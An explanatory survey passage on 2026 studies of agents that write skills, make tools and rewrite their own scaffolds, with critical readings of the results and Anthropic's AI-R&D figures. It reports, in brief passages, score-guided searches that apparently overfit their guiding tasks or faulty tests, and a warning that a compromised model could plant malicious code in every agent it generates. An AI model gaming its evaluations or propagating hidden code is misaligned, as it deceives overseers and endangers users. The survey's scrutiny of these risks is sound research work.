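Written skills might carry over better than programs, since an agent can adapt instructions to a new case. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Each agent attempted each task three times without skills and three times with human-written skills. The skills had to explain how to handle a type of problem, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a particular answer.

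Three of the agents also attempted the tasks with skills of their own. Each agent first wrote the skills, with help from an Anthropic guide to skill-writing, and then tried to solve the task using only those skills.

| Agent | Without skills (%) | Change with its own skills (points) | Change with human-written skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | −8.1 | +18.2 |
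| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | −11.5 | +24.8 |

The agents' own skills lowered their scores by an average of 10.3 points. If the three agents' results are independent, the drop is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This estimate cautiously assumes that an agent's three attempts at a task always end the same way.

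Li, Liu and colleagues found several causes in the records. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written. In other cases, it wrote skills instead of working on the task, or the skills were wrong but written with confidence. Writing skills at the expense of the task is an extreme case of the break-even problem, because the agent does all the work of writing a skill and uses it on just one task. The experiment can't show how well the same skill would work on the tenth task of its kind.

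The agents also wrote their skills before they had solved the task. EvoRepair, the agent that fixed security flaws, wrote its notes after each attempt, and those notes helped. An agent that writes advice before it has any experience can draw only on what its model already knows.

People could add knowledge that the models lacked. Across the 18 combinations of model and scaffold that Li, Liu and colleagues tested, human-written skills raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, fields that models probably learn more about in training. But the average gain probably overstates what a typical skill contributes, because the researchers discarded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

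### Why saved tools go wrong

A tool meant for later tasks has to handle inputs that its maker hasn't seen, and the request for it may be vague. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build tools from loose requirements. (This is a different group from the one behind Live-SWE-agent.) Each model received a description of what a set of tools should do, and had to design the functions' names and inputs as well as write the code.

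The researchers compared the results with 86 working sets of tools, containing 508 tools in all. They also had a fixed model, Qwen3-14B, attempt a series of tasks with the new tools. The table shows the scores, out of 1, of tools made by GPT-5.1. In the last column, the model could run and repair its code in up to ten steps.

| Measure | One attempt | With repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The tools start and respond | 0.759 | 0.941 |
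| The interface matches the original | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| Tests of the tools' output | 0.281 | 0.421 |
| Stricter tests, with invalid and extreme inputs | 0.161 | 0.246 |
| Success on tasks | 0.372 | 0.604 |

Repairs helped on every measure, which is encouraging for an agent with a terminal, since it can always run its own code. But the repairs were better at getting tools to start than at correcting their logic, because a crash produces an error message the model can work from and a wrong number doesn't. The test scores may be somewhat too low, since a sensible tool could fit the loose description and still differ from the original.

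Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for tools that run without errors but give wrong answers. Their agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, worked through sessions of 11 tasks involving unfamiliar data formats and numerical methods. Some tasks required a new tool, which the agent could reuse in later ones. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy saved the code of 222 tools and ran each one on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent hadn't seen. Of these tools, 215 (96.8%) got no answers right.

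A tool can help with the task it was made for and still fail on a later one. Suppose an agent has to read a file of customer records and writes a script that splits each line at the commas. The script works on that file. In the next file, a customer's name is "Smith, Jones and Co.", so the script splits the name in two and puts every later value on that line in the wrong column. Checking the answer to the first task would not have revealed the fault.

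The 96.8% figure comes from one small model and may not be typical. It could also include tools that found the right information but returned it in a format the tests didn't accept. Programs written by people passed all the tests, so the tests were passable, but they may still have rejected some reasonable formats. A few of the agent's tools did well, however, including one that passed every test in three separate runs. In a separate trial with a Claude Sonnet model, the agent scored 95% in a session while relying on a tool that failed all the hidden tests.

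The tools didn't raise the agent's success rate either. Without making tools, it solved 33.7% of the tasks that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy could check. With each of three methods of making tools, it solved between 28.7% and 35.8%.

Faults matter more in tools that can change files or settings. Lu and colleagues warn that an agent's commands may do so irreversibly, and they leave safeguards such as automatic rollback to future work. If an agent saves a faulty script that makes such changes, it can repeat the damage every time it runs the script.

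### Checking a tool before saving it

A team at PayPal tried to keep wrong tools from entering the library. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (Chuang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about tables of sales. A DSL, or domain-specific language, is a small programming language for one kind of work. The agent can answer a question only by combining the operations in its language. It started one experiment with nine operations, which could calculate things like the total or the average of a whole table, but not a separate total for each buyer.

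The agent, which runs on a fixed model, makes up questions and tries to answer them. When it keeps needing an operation that it lacks, it writes one. A new operation has to pass two main checks before it enters the language:

1. The model writes the operation a second time, separately, and both versions must give the same results on the records of 63 invented shops and on awkward inputs such as empty tables.
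2. The results must obey a rule that connects them to operations already in the language. For example, the totals for each buyer must add up to the total for the whole table.

Suppose Ann spends 10, Ben spends 20 and Ann then spends 5. The correct totals are 15 and 20, which add up to 35, the total for the whole table. A faulty operation that keeps only each buyer's latest purchase gives 5 and 20, which add up to 25, so the second check rejects it. Neither check needs anyone to supply the correct answers.

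To test the checks, Chuang and colleagues introduced small errors into the code of 14 operations that the agent had added, producing 138 faulty versions. The checks rejected all 138. Accepting any version that ran, as some systems do, would have let in 129. The result was the same when Gemma, a model from a different company, wrote the second version.

The main danger is a mistake that appears in both versions, because a model that misunderstands an operation once may misunderstand it the same way again. When Chuang and colleagues put the same error in both versions, the checks missed ten of the 138 errors. The checks also missed four of six errors designed to fool them, although most of these could not have affected an answer. They wrongly rejected one of the 14 correct operations.

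The number of question types the agent could answer grew from 10 to 336 for shops, from 15 to 162 for business accounts and from 13 to 248 for hospital records. Some of this growth came from new combinations of the original operations. In the shop experiment, the agent went from 10 types to 63 before it added anything to its language. After several rounds of additions, 116 of the types it could answer used an operation it had added. The agent made up the questions itself, so these totals measure how varied the questions are, not how useful they are.

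These operations carried over to later questions and let the agent answer questions that its language had previously made impossible to answer. But the language was deliberately limited. An agent with a terminal could have calculated each buyer's total with a few lines of Python from the start, so the results don't show that a terminal agent can extend its abilities in the same way.

The checks are easier to transfer than the results. In the earlier example, a script that was wrong in 5% of uses never saved as many tokens as it took to write. If writing it twice doubled the tokens spent to 12,000 but removed the errors, it would recover those tokens by the 30th use, provided the agent reused every script it built. But many useful tools have no equivalent of the rule about totals. Even in this small language, the operation the agent needed most often, finding the most common value in a list,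 had no such rule, and the agent could never add it.

### Starting with an empty library

Yunjue Agent comes closer to the original claim, because it starts with no tools and builds general ones. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a group of cooperating agents that run on Gemini 3 Pro. A manager looks for suitable tools in the library and asks a developer to write any that are missing. An executor then uses them to answer the question. The system works on several questions at once and afterwards merges tools that do similar jobs. The report comes from the company that makes the system.

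Li, Yang and colleagues first gave the agent the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test in many subjects. It made 97 tools, quickly at first and then more slowly, apart from a surge late in the test when the questions shifted from mathematics towards the social sciences. The most used tools across all the benchmarks searched the web, fetched the text of a page and evaluated mathematical expressions.

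The researchers then ran four other benchmarks twice, once starting with no tools and once with the 97 tools already in the library.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, empty start (%) | Accuracy, with library (%) | New tools, empty start | New tools, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 73.5 | 74.6 | 34 | 23 |
| FinSearchComp (finance) | 65.0 | 65.4 | 18 | 8 |
| xbench-ScienceQA (science) | 76.5 | 80.2 | 13 | 0 |
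| xbench-DeepSearch (web research) | 59.7 | 60.6 | 16 | 0 |

The tools clearly carried over, since the system that started with them needed only 31 new ones, compared with 81 for the system that started with none. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, but three of the gains were 1.1 points or less and could easily be chance. The comparison resembles the fourth of the five tests, except that the system that started with no tools kept the ones it made. The difference therefore shows the value of starting with tools, which should shrink as the other system builds its own. Measuring the value of keeping tools at all would require emptying the library after every question.

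Yunjue Agent also scored 73.5% on DeepSearchQA, against 56.6% for Gemini 3 Pro with ready-made web search and Python. Yunjue Agent's own versions of these tools may have been better, but the two systems also divided up the work differently, so the lead can't be credited to the tools alone.

Li, Yang and colleagues chose to improve the agent's tools because a program either runs or fails with an error, which gives a clear signal. But in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's test, 215 tools ran without ever giving a right answer, and this signal would not have caught them. It probably works better for Yunjue Agent's most popular tools, since a failed web search is easier to notice than a wrongly decoded number.

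The savings from reuse were also limited because the executor, which uses the tools, accounted for about 95% of the system's tokens. Building tools and all other work took the remaining 5%, so a library that needed no new tools could cut the total by at most 5%, unless its tools also shortened the executor's work.

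## 2026: can the agent get better at improving itself?

Starting with 97 tools saved Yunjue Agent from writing most of its tools again, but that doesn't show whether it had become better at writing new ones. Many studies have shown agents getting better at their tasks, but far fewer have tested whether an agent got better at improving itself.

A better agent solves more tasks than its predecessor, while a copy is a new agent that works about as well as the one that wrote it. A better improver produces stronger agents from the same starting point, which the fifth test checks. An agent can solve more tasks or write copies without being a better improver.

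### An agent that writes its own replacement

In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. It covers the commands a user can type, how the agent should handle errors and long conversations, and the loop in which a model calls tools and receives the results. He gave the specification to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told it to "implement the spec in a single python file". Claude Code wrote a working program, `agent.py`. Monperrus then gave `agent.py` the same specification and instruction, and it wrote a second agent.

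If s is the specification and F(s, A) is the program that agent A writes from it, the two steps are

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus compared both programs with the specification by hand and found that both satisfied it.

He likens this to a compiler that compiles itself. A compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run. Developers often write a language's compiler in that same language, so they need a working compiler before they can compile their own. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) describes the usual solution, which is to keep a compiled copy of the compiler, typically a slightly older version, and use it to compile the new one. The first copy has to be made with something else, such as a compiler written in another language. Claude Code filled that role in Monperrus's experiment.

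Compiling itself is a good test of a compiler, but it doesn't make the compiler keep getting better. Suppose a developer adds an optimisation that makes compiled programs run twice as fast. The old compiler translates the new source code into a compiler that produces fast programs but is itself slow. When that compiler translates the same source code, it produces a compiler that is fast as well. A third round changes nothing, because the source code is the same. Self-compilation sped up the compiler once, and the idea behind the speedup came from the developer.

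Monperrus's experiment doesn't show even a one-time gain, since he didn't measure how well either agent performs on other tasks. He concludes that improving an agent means improving its specification, and that anyone can then regenerate the code. That is reasonable, but nothing in his loop improves the specification. He also notes that an error in the specification will carry over to every generation.

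The comparison with compilers is loose in one respect, because a compiler does the translation itself, whereas `agent.py` sends text to a language model and runs what comes back. The ability to write the second agent comes mostly from the model, which the agent doesn't rewrite. Monperrus reports that earlier and smaller models fail at the task. The task may not be very hard for a recent model, since mini-swe-agent's main code is only about 100 lines long.

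The model is also a security risk. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert malicious code into every later copy of itself, even though the code appears in no source file. Monperrus warns that a compromised model could likewise insert malicious code into every agent it generates. Nobody can check a model's weights by reading them, as an engineer can with 926 words in five minutes.

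### Hyperagents: an improver that can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), agents edited their own code, but a separate step written by people decided what to change. *Hyperagents* argues that this design suits programming and little else. Practice at fixing software may help an agent edit other agents, because they are software, but practice at writing poetry wouldn't.

The researchers, from Meta and several universities, therefore combined two parts in one program, which they call a hyperagent. A task agent did the task, and a "meta agent", or improver, could edit the whole program, including its own part.

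The first version was deliberately simple. Its task agent called a language model once and returned the reply. Its improver had a bash tool and a file editor, and the prompt printed in the paper contains only an instruction to modify any part of the code in a certain folder. The improver also received the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. The control code kept an archive and chose parents much as the DGM did. The improver couldn't change the underlying model, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing parents.

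One task was to read a machine learning paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. Another was to write a reward function, a formula that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot as it learns. The third was Polyglot, the set of programming exercises. The table gives median test scores, out of 1, from five runs.

| Task | Starting agent | Improver stays fixed | Improver can change | DGM |
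|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.590 |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 | 0.348 |
| Polyglot | 0.084 | – | 0.267 | 0.307 |

For paper review and robots, the last column refers to a DGM whose instructions the researchers had rewritten for those tasks. With its original instructions, the DGM scored 0.0 on both. The hyperagents scored higher than the rewritten version, but the difference was not statistically significant. So they roughly matched the hand-adapted DGM without anyone having to adapt them. On Polyglot, which the DGM was built for, the hyperagents gained 18 points and the DGM 16.5, from different starting scores.

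The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review exaggerates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 0.5, so it is fairer to measure the gain from there. The gain is still real on 100 papers, and the final score is higher than the 0.630 of a reviewer that people had designed for an earlier project.

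The robot results are more impressive because the test differed from the practice task. During the search, the agents wrote reward functions that taught the robot to walk. In the test, they had to write functions that taught it to get its body as high off the ground as possible. The best hyperagents nearly always wrote functions that taught it to jump, while agents from the rewritten DGM often taught it only to stand tall.

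### Testing the improver in a new field

A higher score could come from a better task agent, a better improver or both. To tell these apart, the researchers tested hyperagents from the paper and robot runs on a new job, grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. From each of the five runs, they picked a hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot in a few steps. They kept its improver fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

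They measured the result with a quantity they call improvement@k:

imp@k = (test score of the best agent after k rounds) − (test score of the starting agent)

A separate set of problems determined which agent counted as the best. The researchers also transferred each part of the hyperagent without the other.

| Part taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
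| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The comparison between the first and third rows is very close to the fifth of the five tests. The original improver and the learned one started with the same task agent, had the same number of rounds and faced a job new to both, but the learned improver did far better. Improvers from the rewritten DGM gained nothing when the researchers transferred them in the same way.

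An equal number of rounds doesn't guarantee equal resources, because a learned improver may call the model more often in each round. The researchers acknowledge this and leave a comparison with matched computation for later.

The other reason is that the original improver was very weak. Here too, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and in most runs the original improver failed to fix that in 50 rounds. An improver that had learned only to check earlier results and correct the format could have produced much of the gain. The experiment shows that an improver can learn something useful in one field and apply it in another, but it doesn't show that an improver can learn anything beyond what a competent programmer would have built into the first version.

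A longer experiment fits this interpretation. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original one 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The earlier experience gave the transferred hyperagents a head start, but the original one had nearly caught up by the end. The researchers point out that progress gets harder at higher scores, so a small lead may mean more than it seems.

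Another experiment started with a transferred improver and a good grader that people had designed, which had no formatting fault to repair. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### Tools for making better agents

The improvers started with little more than a terminal and built tools for their own work. One wrote a program that recorded every generation's score and compared recent scores with earlier ones. Another tool stored dated notes in a file. According to one note, generation 55 had judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many, while generation 64 was more balanced. In a later note, an improver reported that generation 66 had accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The improver attributed this to an overcorrection and recommended explicit grounds for rejection.

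These are self-made tools in the sense of the original claim, and they are meant to help produce better agents. The researchers credit them with much of the success in the new field, but base this on reading the code and the notes. Deleting the notes from a learned improver and rerunning the 50 rounds would show how much the notes contribute.

In a side experiment, the researchers let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was random at first. In every run, the hyperagents arrived at versions of a well-known method that gives a bonus to options the search has tried less often. The average score on papers and robots was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with the rule people had designed. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the experiment gave no evidence that the agents can design a better rule than people can.

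Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers think this may be because the tasks and the scoring never changed. They don't claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

### ELITE: choosing changes without task scores

Hyperagents, like the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), rely on costly task scores to decide which agents to develop. Ren, Rong and colleagues asked whether an agent could improve without them. Their method, ELITE (short for Explore-then-Integrate), starts with an agent that has bash and an editor that can replace only whole files. Each of its ten rounds works like this:

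1. A model reads the agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements.
2. The agent makes each change separately, always starting from the same parent.
3. Simple programs check that each changed agent compiles, loads its tools and has altered only permitted files.
4. The agent compares the changes that passed, picks a few that fit together and writes them into a fresh copy of the parent.
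5. Stricter checks run the merged agent through a few prepared situations. If it passes, it becomes the next parent. If not, the old parent stays.

In one round, two changes affected the bash tool. One made the tool report a program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The other let it read long outputs without getting stuck. In a test with a failing program that printed 100,000 lines, the first version timed out, and the second returned every line but no exit code. A version with both changes returned every line and the correct exit code. A search that kept only the better of the two original versions would have lost one improvement.

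The table compares ELITE with the two score-guided systems, the DGM and HGM. All three used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. The DGM and HGM used the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches, while none of the systems used the other two sets.

| System | Pro, 60 tasks (%) | Verified, 50 tasks (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
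| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | $8 |
| ELITE, keeping the top scorer instead of merging | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 | – |
| ELITE without the checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 | – |

ELITE came within two tasks of the others on Pro. On the benchmarks that none of the searches used, ELITE improved while the DGM and HGM stayed about where they had started. The score-guided agents seem to have adapted to the 60 tasks, as Ren and colleagues had warned they might. The version of ELITE that kept the top scorer in each round shows the same pattern, with the best result on Pro and a drop on Polyglot, though it was run only once. Some of these agents may also have adapted to Pro's faulty tests.

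The first four rows of results are fairly stable, since each search method ran three times and its scores varied by only a few points. But the tests on Verified and Polyglot used 50 tasks each, so ELITE's lead over the HGM is about four tasks on Verified and two on Polyglot. A different selection of tasks might have changed that lead. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was again slightly behind on Pro (45.6%, against 50.0% for the DGM and 48.3% for the HGM) and slightly ahead on the other two benchmarks.

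### Why removing the checks was so damaging

Without the checks, ELITE's average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, about 11 points below the starting agent's. Each round builds on the previous round's result, and ELITE keeps no archive to go back to. If a faulty agent becomes the parent, every later agent inherits the fault, and the faulty agent must also make the repair.

In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the stricter checks stopped two of seven merged agents. One put its tool messages in the wrong order, and the other exceeded a limit on the number of calls. The earlier checks were less accurate, rejecting seven of 48 individual changes, six of them wrongly.

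The checks show that an agent runs, but not that it performs well. In this run, the score fell after two of the five merges that ELITE accepted. The checks still give ELITE feedback without task scores, and any agent with a terminal can get this kind of feedback for itself, without a benchmark or answers from outside.

### Did ELITE's improver get better?

Most of the gain in the same run came from the first accepted merge, which raised the score on Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The remaining four merges added only 5 points. Six of the seven individual changes in that first step had scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, so merging contributed little at that stage. It is odd that six separate changes each gained around 20 points. They may all have addressed the same weakness in a crude starting agent, or the starting score may have been low by chance.

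We would expect this pattern from a fixed improver that quickly finds the obvious faults, but it doesn't rule out an improver that is getting better. Telling the two apart requires a version of the experiment in which the original agent makes every edit, and Ren and colleagues don't report one.

They did run ELITE on an agent without such obvious faults. This run started from mini-swe-agent, which has only bash, and used Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model. After ten rounds and six accepted changes, the score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified, and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. Altogether, the agent solved 128 of 160 tasks, up from 114.

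Other newer models gained nothing from self-made tools in the trials on bug-fixing and office work, but here a current model that started from bash seems to have benefited from changes to its scaffold. The gain is about 1.8 times its standard error, though, and comes from a single run. Ren and colleagues also don't report how much the improved agent spent on each task. In another run, ELITE added a review of every finished patch, which uses extra model calls. In one case, the review removed three stray database files with more than 15,000 lines from a patch.

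### SelfSearch: learning from earlier edits

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026; not the group that built SWE-agent) also searches without task scores, but it gives the agent records of earlier edits. Whenever the agent edits itself, the control code records the agent's reasoning, its commands, the results and the changes it made. The new agent reads the latest records before making the next edit. For example, if the previous agent struggled to find something in a long file, the new one may write a search tool.

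The search runs two lines of agents for ten generations. One line is prompted for new capabilities, the other for better ways of changing course when a plan fails. Each agent can read the latest records from both lines. The starting agent is based on the DGM's and has bash, a whole-file editor and written instructions that it can also edit. A stronger model makes the edits, and a cheaper one from the same family attempts the test tasks.

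Terminal-Bench, one of the three tests, consists of 89 jobs that an agent has to complete through a terminal.

| Test and model family | Starting agent (%) | Capability line (%) | Adaptive line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks, GPT-5.6 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks, GPT-5.6 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks, DeepSeek-V4 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
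| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks, DeepSeek-V4 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

Over all 269 tasks, the average gain was about 4 points with GPT-5.6 and 5 with DeepSeek-V4. Extra spending doesn't explain the gains, since the cost per task fell in nine of the 12 comparisons with the starting agent and rose by only about 3% in the others. The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03. Yang and colleagues also ran two score-guided searches for comparison, which cost more and produced agents of roughly the same quality.

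With looser limits, an agent from the $4.03 search solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench jobs. That matches Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had the best result in a public comparison of nine scaffolds using the same model.

The GPT-5.6 search also contains one of the clearest examples of one tool helping to build another. In generation 6, the capability line wrote a text-search tool that limits its output, while the adaptive line wrote a record reader, a program for reading the records of earlier edits. In generation 7, the adaptive agent used its record reader to see how the capability line had built the search tool, then copied the tool and its tests. In the process, it found that the record reader could still return too much text at once, and a limit was added in generation 8.

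The agents used their text-search tools on 9% of the test tasks with GPT-5.6 and 24% with DeepSeek-V4. They never used the record reader on those tasks, so its only use was in making better agents. That use comes closer to the third of the five tests than Sheng's agent did when it used its editor to save a file. But the agent could also have read the records with ordinary shell commands, and Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the step without the reader.

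Even without scores, people helped guide the search. Yang and colleagues revised the search prompts over several trial runs after reading what the agents did. They gave the DeepSeek-V4 prompt extra design advice, such as making sure that the model can reliably call any new tool.

### How much does a better improver add?

Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which the starting agent made every edit. It could read the records and build on the latest code, but its own tools and instructions never changed.

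| Version | GPT-5.6 (%) | DeepSeek-V4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| Each new agent makes the next edit | 76.2 | 86.7 |
| Same, without the records | 74.2 | 83.8 |

The figures are averages of the two lines on the 120 tasks from Verified. Letting the improver change added 1.7 points with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 with DeepSeek-V4. Together, these are 11 more successes in 480 attempts, which could easily be luck, especially with one search per version. In one of the four lines, the fixed improver did slightly better.

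Other studies found larger effects. The same kind of comparison gave a difference of 11 points on SWE-bench for the DGM, and of 16 points on robots and 71 on paper review for hyperagents. One explanation is that a better improver helps most when the first one is poor. The original hyperagent had a one-line prompt and couldn't correct an output format. SelfSearch had less room for improvement because it began with a capable coding agent, a recent model and carefully revised instructions.

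If that is right, the gains from a better improver should shrink as models get stronger, unless improvers discover methods the models don't already know. The studies used different models, tasks and numbers of rounds, so this explanation is only a guess. A direct test would be to rerun the hyperagent experiment starting with a competent improver.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

The largest claims about AI improving AI come from the companies that build it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its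 own models made the ratings. It also reported in September finding no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

These figures can all be true. If the 26% of the work took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, or be about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require cutting the time in half. The true speedup could be higher than 1.35, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to check what it produces.

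The share of code Claude writes is an even weaker guide to speed. If writing code took up a quarter of a researcher's time and Claude did 80% of it without taking any of that time, the researcher would save a fifth of the total and work 1.25 times as fast. Waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would take as long as before.

Hyperagents, ELITE and SelfSearch change only the scaffold Σ and leave the model's weights θ frozen, which limits what they can achieve. At Anthropic, Claude helps train new models, so both θ and Σ can change from one generation to the next. This leaves more room for improvement, but it requires large data centres and many people, and each round takes far longer than rewriting a folder of code.

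It is also much harder to tell what the AI contributed. A new Claude model may benefit from more computing power, better data and new ideas from the staff, as well as the previous Claude's work. To apply the fifth test, Anthropic would have to develop a new model twice from the same starting point and with the same resources, once with Claude's help and once without. Researchers can run that kind of comparison on a small agent for a few dollars.
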